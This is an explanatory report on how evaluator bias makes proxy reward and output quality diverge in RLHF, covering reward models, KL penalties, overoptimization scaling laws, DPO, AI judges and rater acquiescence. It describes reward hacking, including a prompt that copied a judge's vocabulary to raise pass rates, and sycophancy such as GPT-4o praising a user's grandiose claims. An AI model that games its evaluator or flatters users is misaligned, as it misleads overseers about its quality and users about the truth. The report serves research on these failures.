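# Evaluator bias and the divergence between reward and output quality in reinforcement learning from feedback

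## How judgments become a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's fame to the release of ChatGPT. RLHF suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good answer but most people can tell a better answer from a worse one. People compare outputs, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The language model is then trained to produce outputs that the second model scores higher. In newer variants, another AI system does the judging.

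All of these methods raise a score, and the score reflects the errors of whoever or whatever assigns it. Some errors are systematic, such as favouring long answers or passing work that should fail. Training can then raise the score while the answers stop improving or get worse.

In this report, the policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution π(y|x) over outputs y for each prompt x. The evaluator is the person or system that judges outputs, and the proxy reward is the score that training raises.

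### From comparisons to a reward model

Training starts from a language model that can already follow instructions, usually because developers first fine-tuned it on written demonstrations. This starting policy produces several outputs for each prompt, and people compare them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to language models, labelers picked the best of four outputs. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, labelers instead ranked four to nine outputs at a time. Ranking nine outputs yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

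Comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one, but a comparison carries little information. Liu, Shi and Sun's statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of judgments by 1,500 people in 75 countries. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised the user to check recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer, which was more accurate, but also longer and more cautious. The label records only which answer the rater preferred, so a reward model fitted to thousands of such labels may score answers higher for any of those features.

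That model is the reward model. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y). They fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and gives the probability that output y₁ beats output y₂:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. An output that leads by one point has a 73 percent chance, and one that leads by three points has a 95 percent chance. Fitting adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where y_c is the output the rater chose and y_r is the one the rater rejected.

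This formula uses only the differences between scores, so a reward of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with the reward of another output for the same prompt. The raters' habits also affect the rewards. If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60 percent of the time, the best-fitting scores give the longer answer a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, and the reward model does not distinguish this lead from one due to better quality.

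### Optimizing the policy

People now leave the loop. The training program draws a prompt, samples an output from the policy, scores it with the reward model, and adjusts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. It repeats this over many batches of prompts. The usual objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

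The first part is the average reward. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting policy π_ref. The program estimates the divergence by averaging log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over outputs from the current policy. The result is zero if the two policies are identical, and large if the current policy often produces outputs that the starting policy would almost never have produced. The coefficient β sets how strong the penalty is.

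The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The InstructGPT developers applied the penalty at every token (a word or piece of a word) and said they did so to reduce overoptimization.

How much protection this gives is clear from the exact solution of the objective, which Liu and colleagues also set out:

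$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Each output's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A larger β, meaning a heavier penalty, makes that factor grow more slowly but does not correct the reward. If the reward favours long answers, the policy still moves toward them, only less far.

Training approximates this solution in small steps. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm in early systems, limits the size of each update and uses an additional network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes, drops the critic. Instead, it samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward, and usually divides by the group's standard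 deviation. The update then makes outputs with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable.

Best-of-n sampling optimizes outputs without training. It draws n outputs from a fixed policy and keeps the one with the highest score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used it on summaries and described it as "a mildly optimized policy". The KL divergence between best-of-n and the underlying policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. That gives about 0.6 for n = 4, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so each further increase in divergence requires many more samples. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning typically moves the policy much further than best-of-n does. Best-of-n is still useful to researchers because they can vary the optimization strength just by changing n. As with training, stronger optimization can exploit a flawed evaluator, since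 a larger n makes it easier to find an output that scores well because of the flaw.

### AI judges and rubrics

Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single human comparison costs a dollar or more, while a judgment from an AI model costs less than a cent. This difference is a large part of why developers started using AI judges, which are language models that they prompt to compare or grade outputs.

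In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of using such a judge. In one, the judge replaces the human raters and the rest of the pipeline stays the same. The judge receives a prompt and two candidate answers, and the probabilities it assigns to the tokens "1" and "2" become a soft label, such as 60 to 40. Because the order of the candidates can affect these probabilities, the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. They then fitted a reward model to the labels. Human evaluators preferred summaries from the policy trained with this reward model to those of the starting policy 71 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for a policy trained on human comparisons. The difference was not statistically significant.

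In the other arrangement there is no reward model. The judge grades each output from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average grade weighted by the judge's probabilities:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

A judge that puts 20 percent on a grade of 6, 50 percent on 7 and 30 percent on 8 gives a weighted average of 7.1, which the researchers rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Direct grading removes one source of error. A reward model learns from the initial policy's outputs and becomes what Lee and colleagues call "stale" as the policy's outputs change. The judge never learned from those early outputs, so it cannot go stale in that sense. But the policy now trains directly on the judge's grades, so it may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

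A direct grade can also be based on a rubric, a list of criteria, often with weights, that developers write or generate for each prompt. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. One of its ten criteria requires exactly five distinct artifacts, which is easy to check. Another requires that the response convey "a sense of intrigue and mystery", which leaves much to the judge's interpretation. Under the simplest scoring rule, given in *RubricArmor* (2026), the judge passes or fails each criterion, and the reward is the share passed.

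$$s = \frac{v_1 + v_2 + \cdots + v_m}{m}$$

Each v is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so a response that met seven of the ten museum criteria would score 0.7 under this rule. With unequal weights, each verdict counts in proportion to its weight. Some rubrics add criteria with negative weights for common mistakes. A rubric makes the grade easier to inspect, but the verdict on each criterion is still a judgment and can be biased.

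### Quality, bias and noise

Whatever the source of the score, one can write it as a sum:

$$s(x,y) = q(x,y) + b(x,y) + \varepsilon$$

An evaluator's score is q + b + ε, where q is the output's true quality, b is the evaluator's bias and ε is noise. The bias is an error that recurs whenever an output has a certain feature, such as great length or a confident tone. Noise differs from one judgment to the next and averages to zero, so over many outputs the average score is the average quality plus the average bias.

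Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is high-noise and low-bias, while AI-generated preference data is low-noise and high-bias. This is a practitioner's generalization and surely has exceptions, but it explains why cheap, consistent labels can be more dangerous, because collecting more labels averages out noise but does not reduce bias. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) treats disagreement between AI judges as a sign of noise in the reward and suggests combining several judges to reduce it. This works for errors that the judges do not share, but an error common to all of them remains in the combined score.

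The bias and noise terms are less distinct than the equation suggests. A rater's mistake on a single comparison is noise, but a reward model fitted to a finite set of comparisons learns some of these mistakes. It then gives the same wrong score every time it evaluates the same output, so the policy is trained on a biased reward.

Definitions of bias also differ. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) measures bias against the verdict the same judge would have given without distractions such as formatting or presentation order, even if that verdict is wrong. The equation above measures bias against true quality, so a judge that consistently misses a certain kind of mathematical error is biased even without distractions.

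Bias also depends on the outputs the evaluator sees. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) lists vulnerability to shifts in the outputs as a concern separate from systematic bias and from uncertainty in single judgments. In the equation, the average of b can grow even if the function b doesn't change, because training can move the policy toward outputs where b is large.

Divergence means that the average score rises while average quality stalls or falls. Since noise no longer affects these averages, bias must have grown by at least as much as the score rose. Three hypothetical training runs, each raising the proxy reward by three points, illustrate what this definition includes and excludes.

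| Outcome | Change in quality | Change in bias | Change in proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise, gap widens | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| Quality stalls | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| Quality falls | −1 | +4 | +3 |

The proxy reward curve looks the same in all three runs, but the model improved in the run with the widening gap, stopped improving in the stalled run, where the computing budget was wasted, and got worse in the last. Only a stall or a decline in quality counts as divergence. A widening gap may well be an early warning of either, but the model is still improving.

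The literature does not make these distinctions consistently. Liu and colleagues call it reward hacking when outputs reach a high predicted reward without "correspondingly high true utility", which can include a run where both scores rise. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) follows a stricter definition that requires true reward to fall. Lambert uses "over-optimization" for runs in which quality first improves and then declines. The same run can therefore count as a failure in one paper and not in another. Sign conventions also differ. Both surveys subtract the proxy from the true objective, so an overrated output has a negative error in their notation and a positive bias here.

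Nobody observes q directly, so experiments substitute a reference reward. This is a score from an evaluator that is better but still biased, and that is not used in training.

### Three kinds of agreeableness

People often call an evaluator "too agreeable", and the phrase covers at least three different faults.

Acquiescence is the tendency to answer "yes" or "agree" whatever the question. An acquiescent judge may say yes to both "Is this answer correct?" and "Is this answer wrong?", so the effect on training depends on how the question is worded. Acquiescence raises scores if every line of a rubric describes a virtue, but a line that asks whether the response contains an error lowers them. An equal shift for every output would be harmless, because the Bradley-Terry formula and GRPO both work with differences between scores. Pass-or-fail verdicts rarely shift equally, though. An extra yes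 can't raise the score of a good output that already passes, but it can raise the score of a poor one, which shrinks the difference between them.

Leniency is the tendency to accept wrong or incomplete work, however the question is worded. The evaluator may have a low standard or may miss the mistake. Two rates measure the effect on reward. The true positive rate is the share of good outputs that the evaluator accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of bad outputs that it accepts. If a pass receives a reward of 1 and a fail receives 0, the average reward is higher for good outputs than for bad ones by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. With a true positive rate of 95 percent, this difference is 0.90 when the false positive rate is 5 percent and 0.50 when it is 45 percent. If the evaluator accepts all kinds of bad output equally often, the training signal is weaker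 but still favors good outputs. Leniency is more dangerous when the evaluator misses some kinds of error more often than others, because the policy can then gain reward by making the errors that pass.

An evaluator may favour outputs that agree with a belief the user has stated or implied, even if it is strict about everything else and unaffected by the wording of questions. A rater who shares the belief may mistake agreement for accuracy, and Lambert points to preference data that gives too much weight to being supportive and too little to being accurate. Training then rewards the policy for endorsing the user's view wherever a prompt reveals it, which makes the policy sycophantic. Lambert cites an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025, after which the model told a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet" that this was "incredibly powerful".

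A single verdict is rarely enough to identify the fault that produced it. Suppose a user proposes a wrong solution, the policy endorses it, and a judge answers yes when asked whether the response is good. The judge could be inclined to answer yes, could have missed the error, or could favor responses that agree with the user. Reversing the wording of the question tests for the first fault, submitting work with known errors and no user opinion tests for the second, and changing the user's stated belief while keeping the response fixed tests for the third.

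## The curve: reward rises, quality peaks and falls

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020) measured the divergence in models trained to summarize Reddit posts. The researchers trained a series of policies against the same reward model and varied the optimization strength through the KL penalty. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with those the posters had written. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the labelers' preference for the policies' summaries fell behind what the reward model predicted and then dropped. For the most heavily optimized policies, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference.

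The researchers saw the same pattern with ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. With best-of-n selection, quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level under ROUGE than under any of their reward models, which were better evaluators.

To map the curve precisely, researchers need measurements at many levels of optimization, and human labels are too expensive for that.

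### A reward model in the role of the human

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human evaluators by using a model instead. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. These scores are the reference reward, which the paper calls the gold reward. They used the model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as preferred, and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized policies against these proxies, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked both the proxy and reference rewards. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy's average was zero.

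One prompt in their data was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 sampled answers, the one with the highest proxy reward was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a reference reward of 0.48. Among 100, it was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a reference reward of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, and the reference reward rose to 0.55. The reference reward for single prompts jumps around like this, but averaged over many prompts it rises smoothly, peaks and falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising.

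Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fit the averaged reference reward R:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. The coefficient α describes the initial improvement and β describes how quickly it wears off. Both depend on the optimization method and the reward model.

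The reference reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the reference reward is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. The peak is therefore at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the reference reward is β exp(α/β − 1).

The table gives a worked example with invented coefficients: α = 1 for both methods, β = 0.25 for best-of-n and β = 0.5 for reinforcement learning.

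| d | KL divergence | Reference reward, best-of-n | Reference reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 (peak) | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 0.87 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 4 | 16 | 0.00 | 1.23 |

In this example, best-of-n peaks at about 147 samples. It would lose the whole gain at a KL divergence of 16, but the damage is limited because getting there would take about 24 million samples. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Its curve is also flatter near the top, which makes the peak hard to locate with noisy measurements. The reference reward stays within 10 percent of its maximum between KL divergences of 4 and 16, and it returns to zero only at about 55.

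The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6, and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very early in training, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which seemed to grow roughly linearly with d at larger distances, with no bend where quality began to fall.

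### What moves the peak

The size of the reward model had the clearest effect. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, larger reward models gave higher peaks, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across all sizes and let only β fall as the reward model grew. The peak's position and height depend exponentially on α/β, so a modest change in β can shift both substantially. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to about 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data.

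More comparisons also helped, though the coefficients did not follow a simple rule. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the reference reward substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change it.

A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher reference reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and reference reward, although one might expect the larger policy to find the reward model's flaws sooner. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, so they could have missed a trend.

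The penalty on KL divergence worked like early stopping. A stronger penalty made a run settle at a lower KL divergence, but policies trained with different penalties had the same reference reward at the same KL divergence. A stronger penalty also raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between the two rewards, so the researchers turned the penalty off in their other experiments. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

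A later experiment in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) fits this picture reasonably well. Tuning the penalty improved PPO's reference reward, as a better stopping point would. But PPO with a tuned penalty did not match a method that retrains the reward model during PPO, either in the best reference reward or in the reward at a given KL divergence.

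The KL divergence at which quality peaks under one optimization method does not carry over to another. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in reward. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL divergence without changing the proxy or reference reward. The two methods looked much more alike when reference reward was plotted against proxy reward, though reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two and then peaked at a higher reference reward.

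In all these findings, a large reward model stands in for the human, and the experiment treats its scores as correct by definition. This model, from InstructGPT, learned from people's comparisons and may well have absorbed some of their biases, which the experiment then counts as quality. If the model overrates long answers, a policy that pads its answers appears to improve. The measured divergence comes only from the proxy's failure to copy the large model. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, because labels can also differ from what people actually want. They add that the synthetic setup may not transfer to real settings, for instance because reward models' errors are correlated with one another. The 2020 summarization study used real labelers, so it is important evidence that the curve is not an artifact of the synthetic setup.

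The design caught on anyway because it is cheap. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) adopted it and described the same pattern, in which a fixed reward model's score almost always improves under optimization, while the reference reward improves "for some initial period" and then often regresses.

### How much optimization a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues left open how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed an answer in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026). In their proposal, the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow.

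They derive this from a simplified model. Each possible output has a quality drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and any given output is a relevant answer to a given prompt with probability p. In this model, no policy can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The ceiling combines a limit from KL divergence with a limit from the labeled data. A policy that picks outputs without any knowledge of their quality achieves average quality, and moving away from that policy by a KL divergence of K can improve on the average by at most σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, and the labels carry no information about the rest, so the policy can at best pick the top output among those that are both labeled and relevant. The expected maximum of N normal draws is about σ√(2 log N) for large N, which is why the amount of data appears inside a logarithm.

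How much optimization is worth doing therefore depends on the data. While K is below log(pM), the policy has not used all the information in the labels. Once K is well above log(pM), moving the policy further cannot improve quality, and with an imperfect proxy it may reduce it. Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow in step with log(pM), which increases slowly. Doubling the number of comparisons adds only log 2, or about 0.7, to the KL divergence that the data justify. Doubling the gain requires log(pM) to quadruple, which means going from about 1,000 relevant comparisons to about a trillion.

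The formula describes a ceiling that levels off, but it does not predict how steeply a particular policy declines after its peak. Predicting that decline still requires a fitted curve such as Gao and colleagues'. The two laws agree early on, since √K is the same quantity as d and quality at first rises roughly in proportion to it under both.

The researchers tested the law with the 70-billion-parameter reward model Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the reference. This model labeled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts from a public dataset of chatbot conversations. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each amount of data, from 600 comparisons upward, the researchers varied n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average reference reward. They checked which function of M best fit these peaks.

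For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation (an R² of 0.992), compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. Without label noise, R² was between 0.97 and 0.99 for all three proxies. Adding noise that changed about a third of the labels lowered R² to about 0.95 or 0.96 for the two smaller proxies. Replacing best-of-n with exponential reweighting of sampled outputs, which approximates the ideal solution of the RLHF objective, gave similar results.

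Returns clearly diminish sharply, but the exact form is less certain. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well as its square root, with an R² of 0.990, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. This is unsurprising because log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the two functions look similar over so short a range. For the larger proxies without noise, the square root of log M fitted significantly better. The fit does not depend on the reference rewards being exactly normally distributed, since they were not in the four prompts that the researchers inspected. The researchers left training policies with reinforcement learning and using human labels to future work.

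### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the best known, starts from the exact solution of the RLHF objective. Solving that equation for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that is the same for all outputs to a prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons by minimizing the average of

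$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

where y_c is the chosen output and y_r the rejected one. The policy now doubles as its own reward model. It never samples outputs to be scored during training, so one might hope that it has no evaluator to exploit.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logarithmic loss with other functions. They tested seven values of β for each method. Their proxy for quality was the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to those in the dataset. For all three methods, this win rate still rose and then fell as KL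 divergence grew. Runs with a weak constraint did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The experiment therefore supports a curve that rises and then falls, but doesn't determine its exact equation.

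Model size mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. This is probably because the policy and reward model are the same network in these methods, so a larger policy is also a larger evaluator. Gao and colleagues had found that quality declines less with larger evaluators.

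The evidence is limited because GPT-4, the judge, has its own biases. Rafailov and colleagues also concede that reward hacking "is not well-defined" without an explicit proxy reward. The nearest substitutes, the training loss and the accuracy of the policy's implied rewards on preference pairs, had little relation to the win rate among models of the same size, so someone tracking only those measures could miss the decline.

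Reward and quality can diverge even when the optimizer changes only the prompt and not the model's weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system that used an AI judge's verdicts to search for better prompts. One revised prompt raised the share of rationales that the judge passed from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at identifying defects, which was the actual task, stayed the same. This is a single case with no measured curve, and quality stalled rather than fell.

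### Relabelling during training

If a reward model fails on outputs it has never seen, an obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this iterated RLHF. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, and the coefficients stay the same throughout:

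$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta \log k)$$

The last term, βd log k, is the benefit of relabelling. Setting the slope to zero again puts the peak at d = k exp(α/β − 1), which is k times as far out as before. The reference reward there is also k times as high, so each round would add the same gain as the first. Gao and colleagues did not expect this to hold for arbitrarily many rounds.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds of 6,000 PPO steps each. In every round, a 7-billion-parameter reference model relabeled fresh outputs for 1,000 instructions. The new reward models were more robust and the reference reward rose, but for most setups the gains shrank after about three rounds. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth round in every setup, so relabeling is only a partial remedy.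 The results also contradict the assumption of constant coefficients.

Training each new reward model on the pooled comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. Restarting the policy from its original version in every round was safer, though it limited how far optimization could go. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization, even after the reward model had been corrected. The experiments used small models, and the reference model again took the place of people.

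### Other shapes of the curve

An imperfect score does not by itself make quality peak and then fall, although Wang and colleagues describe the decline as unavoidable. They call reward hacking "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks", whether the feedback comes from people, AI judges or programs that check answers. In Wahi's counterexample, a proxy adds the same constant to every true reward. It still ranks all outputs correctly, so selecting harder by it never lowers quality. Whether quality falls depends on where the proxy's errors lie relative to the outputs that optimization favours.

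*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four shapes for the curve of quality against proxy reward in best-of-n and similar methods.

| Shape | Quality as optimization increases | Typical relation between proxy reward and quality |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Keeps rising | Higher-scoring outputs are better throughout |
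| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls | Higher-scoring outputs are better, except near the top |
| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises | Higher-scoring outputs are worse, except near the top |
| Immediate decline | Falls from the start | Higher-scoring outputs are worse throughout |

A toy example from their paper shows how the hump arises. Let u be an output's rank by proxy reward, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let its quality be proportional to u¹²(1 − u). Quality rises with rank up to u = 12/13, or about the 92nd percentile, and falls to zero at the top. The average quality under best-of-n is proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)), which is highest at n = 12 and n = 13. It falls at larger n because selection increasingly favors outputs ranked above the quality peak, and by n = 156 it is back to the value for a single random output.

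A proxy that alternates between overrating and underrating outputs along its scale can produce a curve with several turns, so the four shapes are best read as the simplest cases. Khalaf and colleagues state that the curve can change direction at most once for any bounded measure of quality. This claim is too strong, though it is true if quality itself changes direction at most once as the proxy reward rises, as in the toy example.

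They also looked for these shapes in practice. They trained reward models with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by a larger reference model, then applied them to 12,600 answers for each of 800 prompts. With some reward models, the reference reward rose and then fell as n increased. With others, it fell from the first increase in n, so it was best not to select at all. With a few, it fell or stayed flat at small and medium n and then rose suddenly at large n, which the researchers leave unexplained.

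The rise and fall in quality was more pronounced when the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, and more apparent with less training data. In a separate test, Khalaf and colleagues corrupted a proxy only among its top 5 percent of outputs and left it perfect elsewhere. From about n = 50, plain best-of-n did noticeably worse than a softer rule that sometimes picks lower-scoring candidates. So small a flaw matters because 50 random outputs have a 92 percent chance of including at least one from the top 5 percent.

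## Human evaluators: what they favour and how training misleads them

The point at which quality peaks depends on the evaluator's errors. When a reward model is fitted to human comparisons, many of its errors come from the people who made those comparisons. Survey researchers have studied one human error, acquiescence, for decades. Their methods show how to distinguish a bias from a sincere answer, but only some of their findings apply to people who compare AI outputs.

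### Acquiescence in surveys

Survey researchers detect acquiescence by asking people about both a statement and its opposite, such as "I enjoy socializing" and "I don't enjoy socializing". Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, reviewed dozens of such studies. Across seven of them, an average of 22 percent of people agreed with both statements, while 10 percent disagreed with both. Carelessness alone should produce both contradictions about equally often, so the difference suggests a bias toward agreeing. Across ten studies, 52 percent agreed with an assertion but only 42 percent disagreed with its opposite. Krosnick put the average effect at about 10 percent and found comparable effects in true/false and yes/no questions.

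Some researchers instead count yes answers, as Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) did when it measured the share of respondents who answered yes to at least 10 of 15 questions. This is quick, but it works only if few people could truthfully say yes that often. Personality tests use balanced scales, in which agreement indicates more of a trait on half the items and less of it on the other half, so someone who agrees with everything scores near the middle. *Measuring single constructs by single items* warns that balancing is unlikely to remove the bias completely, partly because the two halves may not attract it equally. *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* argues that reversing items is almost never a good way to handle response bias. Reversed items are still useful for measuring acquiescence, even when they don't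 cancel it.

The figure of 10 percent is an average over very different groups. In August 2025, researchers showed survey respondents one of two opposite versions of political claims, for instance that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump or that he had not. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* reports that the wording changed the rate of endorsement by about 12 percentage points on the online platform Lucid/Cint, but by only about 5 points on a higher-quality panel. An earlier experiment on Lucid/Cint had suggested that people with postgraduate degrees were the most acquiescent. That pattern did not appear on the higher-quality panel, and the researchers attribute it to inattentive and fraudulent respondents, whom attention checks did not fully screen out. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) also found that the size of the bias varies with the sample and with what the questions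 measure. A developer who hires raters online would therefore have to test its own raters instead of relying on a figure from the survey literature.

Psychologists usually attribute acquiescence to an agreeable personality, and sociologists to deference toward interviewers of higher status. Krosnick adds satisficing, or settling for an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. Most people look first for reasons to agree, and those who tire early never get to the reasons to disagree. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes a similar two-step process in which people automatically accept a statement as they take it in, and some then skip the effort of reconsidering it. Satisficing is more likely when a task is hard or a person's ability or motivation is low.

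The tendency to acquiesce is only partly a stable trait. The correlation between two measurements of it falls from about 0.75 when they are a month apart to about 0.35 when they are four years apart. Within one questionnaire, people also acquiesce more consistently on questions that are close together, which Krosnick takes as a sign of a passing, mood-like state.

### From surveys to ratings

Pairwise comparisons, the usual data for reward models, avoid acquiescence in the strict sense because the rater chooses between two outputs rather than saying yes or no to one. Acquiescence can still affect yes/no judgments of a single output. Survey researchers use forced choices as a benchmark for measuring it. Across eight studies in Krosnick's review, 14 percent more people agreed with an assertion than chose the same view when it was presented beside the alternative.

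Satisficing carries over more directly, since checking a long answer is hard work. People who satisfice when reading a list of options tend to pick one near the top. Raters may likewise favour whichever output they read first, but developers can turn this bias into noise by randomizing the order. Randomizing does not help if raters save effort by relying on a feature of the output itself, such as a confident tone, because that feature is present whatever the order.

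The link between acquiescence and sycophancy is only an analogy, because a survey respondent agrees with a researcher's statement, while a hired rater usually reads someone else's conversation with a model and chooses between responses that agree or disagree with that person. Politeness toward an interviewer doesn't explain the rater's choice, so evidence that raters favour agreement has to come from preference data.

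### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which raters chose the more helpful of two responses. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices:

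$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here φᵢ is +1 if response A has more of feature i, −1 if response B has more, and 0 if they do not differ. The weight αᵢ measures how much the feature matters when the others are equal. The regression predicted 71.3 percent of choices in held-out data, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset. The features therefore seem to cover much of what a reward model can learn from these labels.

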